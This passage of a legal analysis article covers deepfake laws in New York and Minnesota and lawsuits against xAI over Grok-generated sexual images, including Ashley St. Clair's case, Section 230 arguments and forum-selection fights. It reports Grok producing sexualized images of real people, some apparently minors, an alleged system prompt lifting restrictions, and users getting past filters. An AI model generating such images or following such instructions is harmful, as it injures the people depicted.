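New York has focused on people who publish deepfakes. Since 2023 it has been a misdemeanor there to share a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent and with intent to harm that person's emotional, financial or physical welfare. Federal prosecutors have a somewhat easier task in cases involving adults, because they can prove actual harm instead of intent to harm. New York also lets victims sue people who publish sexual deepfakes of them, a private right of action that Goldberg found missing from the state's stalking law.

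On September 14, 2026, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of 12 websites that hosted sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, mostly celebrities and public figures. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, reported that Bragg cited the 2023 law when asked what authority his office was using. He said his office could act against any website accessible from Manhattan, which is a very broad view of its reach. Federal agencies had seized two similar domains in June.

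Seizing a site can remove thousands of images without a separate request for each, and victims don't have to find their own pictures first. Seizure works best against sites devoted to deepfakes, since prosecutors are unlikely to seize X over the NCII on it. Cole also described a newer kind of image on X, which AI has altered to show a woman in more revealing clothes but not fully naked. The New York law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act generally don't cover these images if they show no exposed intimate parts or sexual conduct.

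Minnesota targets the tools used to make the images, which is closer to what Goldberg proposed after the Swift deepfakes. Its law against nudification technology took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each "access, download, or use". This approach lets the state act before anyone publishes a picture.

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, asked a federal court to block the law three days before it took effect. The company argued that it faced strict liability with no safe harbor, and would have to restrict Grok's image editing. Mike Masnick (2026), who has defended Section 230 against claims like Goldberg's, thinks little of nudify apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad". He argued in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that it might even cover people who edit pictures of themselves. Minnesota's highest court had previously upheld the state's NCII law and explained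 what made it constitutional, and he accused legislators of ignoring that guidance.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota also turned against the law after supporting an earlier version. It said that creating the technology is protected speech, though it accepted that the images can do real damage to people. If courts agree that the technology is protected, regulating toolmakers directly will be difficult, even with a better-drafted law than Minnesota's.

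Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's law in an emergency ruling on July 31 and again on September 4. According to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026), which relayed a Politico report, Frank faulted xAI for waiting nearly three months to sue. He also found that the state's interest in preventing "undisputed harm" from nudification clearly outweighed any harm to the company. Minnesota can enforce the law for now, but it could still lose the case, as Frank has yet to rule on xAI's free speech arguments, which the Justice Department largely supported.

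## Can the maker of an AI image generator be held liable?

Goldberg represents Ashley St. Clair, a conservative writer and influencer who has a child with Elon Musk. St. Clair sued Musk's company xAI in New York on January 15, 2026, over sexual deepfakes of her that its chatbot Grok generated. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims no right to sue a platform, so she relies mostly on ordinary injury law and asks a court to treat an image generator as a dangerous product. So far, the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case.

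### The Grok images

xAI built Grok into the social network X, which it owned, so that users could tag the chatbot in a post and ask it to edit a photograph. Grok then posted the result publicly as a reply. Only premium subscribers could do this at first, but in December 2025 image generation opened to everyone on X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Within weeks, people were using it to undress strangers.

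Nolan reported in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex* (2026) that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to the ABA Journal, plaintiffs in a California class action allege that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days and that 41% to 65% of them, or 1.8 to 2.9 million, had sexualized content. The two estimates are roughly compatible, but neither measures the number of victims, because one person can appear in many images and some people wanted the pictures. Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design*, notes a theory that the trend began with adult performers asking Grok for sexual images of themselves.

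St. Clair alleges that X users found photographs of her fully clothed at 14 and asked Grok to undress her, and that Grok did so. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, one such image showed her in a bikini. Other images allegedly showed her as an adult in sexual poses, or in a bikini covered with swastikas (she is Jewish).

She says she reported the images to X, which first replied that they did not violate its policies and later promised not to let anyone use or alter images of her without her consent. TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images* attributes the promise to Grok. This could matter because a chatbot's promise doesn't show that anyone at the company knew about her or agreed to anything. Her reports to X are better evidence that the company knew. She alleges that new images kept appearing and that X retaliated by removing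 her premium subscription and verification mark and stopping her from earning money on an account with a million followers.

xAI responded to the Associated Press with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", Delouya and Gold reported in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*. This doesn't contradict the allegation about the bikini image, because Musk denied only knowing of naked ones.

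The day before St. Clair sued, X announced that Grok would stop editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing in places where that is illegal. It also limited image generation to paying accounts, which it said would improve accountability. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking down a class action lawsuit filed over Grok undressing controversy* reports that the California plaintiffs call an earlier version of that limit a way to profit further from the victims. Nolan reported that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found people getting around the restrictions through Grok's own website.

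### What St. Clair would have to prove

St. Clair brought nine claims. Reporters mostly quoted the original complaint, but C.A. Goldberg had published an amended one by January 23, so some details may have changed.

To win a design defect claim in New York, she must show that xAI marketed a product that was not reasonably safe and that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. A jury weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers, and normally considers whether a safer design was feasible. But a judge must first accept that Grok is a product. Courts developed these rules for physical goods such as cars, and xAI could argue that a chatbot is a service.

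St. Clair alleges that xAI put no effective guardrails on image generation while publicly claiming strong protections, according to Storyboard18's *Mother of Elon Musk’s child sues xAI over sexually explicit deepfakes*. Lawyers for Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, make more specific allegations in a UK lawsuit. They allege that xAI weakened earlier safety filters and that Grok's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot, told it to "assume good intent" and that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content". As a result, they say, Grok processed requests other chatbots would refuse, as JURIST reported in *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). If St. Clair's lawyers can prove something similar through discovery, they will have evidence that xAI chose the design deliberately.

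The restrictions xAI added in January suggest that a safer design was possible. Federal evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using later improvements to prove that the original product was defective, but she could use them to show that a safer design was feasible if xAI disputes it. The gaps in those restrictions help xAI a little, because they suggest that blocking every such image is hard. But the law doesn't require a perfect product, and a filter that stopped most of the images would presumably have spared St. Clair a good deal of harm.

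xAI's main answer will probably be that its users are to blame. It took that position when it sued one of them, a man whom it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material with prompts that he engineered to defeat Grok's safeguards, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. This is a reasonable argument about someone who works hard to get around a filter. It is weaker against St. Clair's account, in which people asked openly on X and got what they asked for. In New York, other people's wrongdoing doesn't automatically excuse a defendant who could have foreseen it, and xAI would struggle to call the later images unforeseeable if she had already complained.

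The public nuisance claim requires an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as public health or safety. The number of images and the range of people affected support the claim. A separate group of plaintiffs is suing xAI over sexual images that abusers generated from photos of them as minors. They also claim public nuisance, and a lawyer told Michigan Public (2026) that the claim means the problem extends beyond their clients.

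A private person who sues over a public nuisance in New York must show an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Goldberg told People magazine that nobody had borne the brunt more than St. Clair, but that is a difference in degree rather than kind. The alleged retaliation against her account may better meet this requirement, since most people whom Grok undressed in images didn't also lose income from X. A New York appeals court rejected a nuisance case against gun manufacturers in 2003, partly because the harm depended on criminals who misused the guns. xAI could likewise argue that the harm depended on users who misused Grok. St. Clair can reply that gun manufacturers don't fire the guns, whereas Grok itself produced and posted the picture.

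St. Clair's other claims include manufacturing defect, marketing defect, negligence and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026), as well as infliction of emotional distress. They vary in strength:

- A manufacturing defect usually means that one unit came out wrong, like a car with a badly fitted brake. That sits awkwardly with her allegation, quoted in The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI*, that xAI's profiting from deepfakes "is intentional". Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories, though.
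- A marketing defect generally means a failure to warn. As in Herrick's case, a warning to the victim would not have stopped the abusers, and the people using Grok knew what they were doing.
- Negligence looks stronger, because she says she told the company about the problem and it continued.
- Unjust enrichment requires her to show that xAI gained something at her expense. It would be hard to trace any particular revenue to pictures of her.

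None of these claims depends on the statutory definition of an intimate image. This helps St. Clair with the bikini pictures, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act generally does not cover.

### Whose content is a Grok image?

Besides her usual design argument, Goldberg has a second way around Section 230 in St. Clair's case, because xAI's own software made the images. The argument runs as follows:

1. Section 230 protects a company only when "another information content provider" supplied the information at issue.
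2. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.
3. Grok generated the images, and xAI built and operates Grok.
4. xAI is therefore at least partly responsible for creating them, so Section 230 does not protect it from claims over them.

St. Clair's complaint puts the conclusion more bluntly. "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation," it reads, according to The Verge.

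The first two premises come from the statute, and xAI would struggle to deny that Grok generated the images. But it can argue that generating an image at a user's request doesn't make the company a creator of it. A user chose the photograph and wrote the prompt, and the deepfake wouldn't exist otherwise. On this view, Grok resembles photo-editing software, or the Grindr features that the Second Circuit called "neutral assistance".

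This reply shows that the user was also responsible, but it does not rule out the company's responsibility, because the words "in part" allow two parties to create the same content. The reply also resembles the "but-for" reasoning that Goldberg objected to in *Herrick*. Courts often ask more narrowly whether the company helped develop whatever made the content unlawful. In St. Clair's account, the users supplied ordinary clothed photographs and asked for something sexual, and Grok added the nudity and poses she is suing over. Someone using traditional editing software would have had to draw or paste those in.

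Liability would be less clear in other cases. If a user uploads an image that is already sexual and asks Grok to brighten it, the user has supplied nearly everything objectionable. A user who writes a long, detailed prompt also bears more of the responsibility, though probably not all of it, because Grok still turns the words into a realistic picture of somebody.

The argument also applies to only some of the places where an image spreads. When Grok posts an image in reply to a request, xAI has both made and published it. But if someone saves the image and uploads it to an unrelated forum, the forum can still invoke Section 230 because it did not create the image.

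No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers images that Grok generates. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the law doesn't protect AI-generated content, but remarks at a hearing don't bind other judges. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Nolan that AI platforms lack the protections that social media companies have. He may well be right, but that depends on how judges rule.

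The suit over images of minors may produce a ruling first. Three Tennessee teenagers filed it in California in March 2026, and Miller wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) that it could test the boundaries of Section 230. Two more plaintiffs joined in July and added Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. The plaintiffs also accuse the companies of benefiting from sex trafficking. Section 230 doesn't bar every trafficking claim, so a judge could let part of the case continue without deciding who created the images.

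Section 230 doesn't bind foreign courts. In March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court banned Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images and attached daily fines, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. The ruling shows that a court can hold the toolmaker responsible, but it is little evidence of how an American judge would interpret Section 230.

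Winning this argument could create a First Amendment problem for St. Clair. If the images are xAI's own content, the company may claim that the First Amendment protects them, much as it has argued that Minnesota's nudification law violates free speech. She would then want the judge to focus on the product's safety. xAI's lawyers will probably try to make these two positions look contradictory, but they are compatible, because a company can design a product badly and also be responsible for what the product makes.

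### The fight over Texas

Goldberg's firm filed the case in state court in New York City, where St. Clair lives. xAI moved it to federal court in Manhattan the same day and sued St. Clair in the Northern District of Texas. It accused her of violating its terms of service, which contain a forum-selection clause limiting which courts may hear disputes between the parties. The Texas suit is a separate case, although news reports called it a countersuit. xAI asked for more than $75,000, the threshold for most federal suits between citizens of different states.

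xAI complained in its Texas filing that St. Clair had "declared her intention to sue" in New York. Goldberg told CNN she had never heard of a defendant suing somebody "for notifying them of their intention to use the legal system". She told the Associated Press that the move was "jolting" and that St. Clair would defend her choice of New York, but added that any jurisdiction would recognize the essence of the claims.

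St. Clair told Nolan that the terms shouldn't apply because she was suing over images created without her consent, not over her own use of X. Her argument has some merit, since a woman without an account could suffer the same injury without having agreed to any terms. But according to xAI, St. Clair had agreed to bring "any disputes" with the company in Texas, and that wording isn't limited to disputes about her use of X.

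The choice of court is odd even for a Texas company. X had just moved its headquarters to Bastrop, Texas, when it rewrote its terms in late 2024, but the courts it picked were "nowhere near Bastrop", as Transnational Litigation Blog noted in *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024). Republican presidents appointed 10 of the Northern District's 11 active judges, and the district assigns cases based on where in the district the plaintiff files. Eric Goldman, who disagrees with Goldberg about design claims, told KQED that X was engaged in "a form of judge shopping". xAI's suit went to Judge Reed O'Connor, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. O'Connor has owned stock in Tesla, Musk's car company, so ethics experts have raised concerns about his role in Musk-related cases.

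In New York, St. Clair asked for an immediate order to stop xAI from allowing more deepfakes of her. The judge denied the request in January but told xAI to explain why an injunction should not follow, and asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas, Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). The denial did not decide whether her claims were valid.

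On June 23 the New York court enforced the forum-selection clause and ordered the transfer. According to PPC Land, St. Clair had conceded seeing the terms. She therefore could not make the simplest argument against the clause, that she never knew about it. Under Supreme Court precedent, judges must enforce a valid clause in all but exceptional cases, and the inconvenience of suing far from home rarely qualifies.

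The transfer could affect which law applies as well as how far the parties travel. When a case is transferred under a forum-selection clause, the new court applies its own state's choice-of-law rules, so a Texas judge would use Texas rules to decide which state's injury law governs. If Texas law governs, St. Clair would generally have to prove that a safer alternative design existed. The judge would also follow the Fifth Circuit's decisions on Section 230. St. Clair would then no longer be bound by the Second Circuit's reasoning in *Herrick*, but a Texas federal judge has already rejected a design claim against Snap.

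St. Clair asked the Second Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an unusual order directing the lower court to undo the transfer. A party normally can't appeal a transfer immediately, so this was one of her few options. She also asked the New York judge to pause the transfer in the meantime. The judge refused in July because St. Clair had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). There is no public report of how the Second Circuit ruled.

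xAI's own suit has moved slowly. In April St. Clair asked the Texas court to dismiss it as "jurisdictional bullying". In August xAI urged the court to keep it, arguing that she had breached the terms and that her case belonged in Texas, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. No decision on that request has surfaced either. If her own case is now in Texas, xAI has already obtained most of what it wanted from the clause, and the second suit mainly adds the threat that she will have to pay damages for having sued.

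### Why the California case stayed put

Another firm, Berger Montague, filed a class action against xAI in San Jose on January 23, eight days after St. Clair sued. The complaint, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), also concerns Grok deepfakes and includes design-defect and negligence claims. By the summer the case had four plaintiffs, all using pseudonyms. Three are X users who say Grok generated altered images of them in the first days of January.

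xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to send this case to Texas too, or to pause it during related criminal proceedings. In September Pitts refused to do either, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The result was not a foregone conclusion, as three other judges in the same district had already enforced X's Texas clause.

The outcome most likely differed because the California plaintiffs did not concede what St. Clair conceded. xAI argued that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about the updated terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and hadn't specified which plaintiff saw which one. They added that xAI had changed the terms during the lawsuit, and that one man had opened his account in 2009 under terms that did not bind users to future revisions.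 The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to use X. She says someone else used Grok to sexualize childhood photographs of her, and nobody posted the results on X.

An unrelated privacy case shows how much the concession can matter. In August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman, who sits in the same courthouse as Pitts, refused to transfer *Skaggs v. X.AI* because Grok's screens did not give the user reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. The notice was in small gray type at the bottom of a black page, well away from the buttons. xAI cited the St. Clair ruling, but Freeman distinguished it because St. Clair had admitted seeing the terms. In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman thinks xAI could easily fix the problem, for instance by requiring a second click.

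Pitts's ruling puts the California plaintiffs under different precedents, though it does not mean they have a stronger case against Grok. The Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon* decision, which helped Goldberg against Omegle, binds Pitts but would not bind a judge in Texas. A better sign-up page could send more of xAI's future disputes with its users to Texas, but its terms would not bind a teenager who has never opened Grok and whose classmate uploads her yearbook photo.
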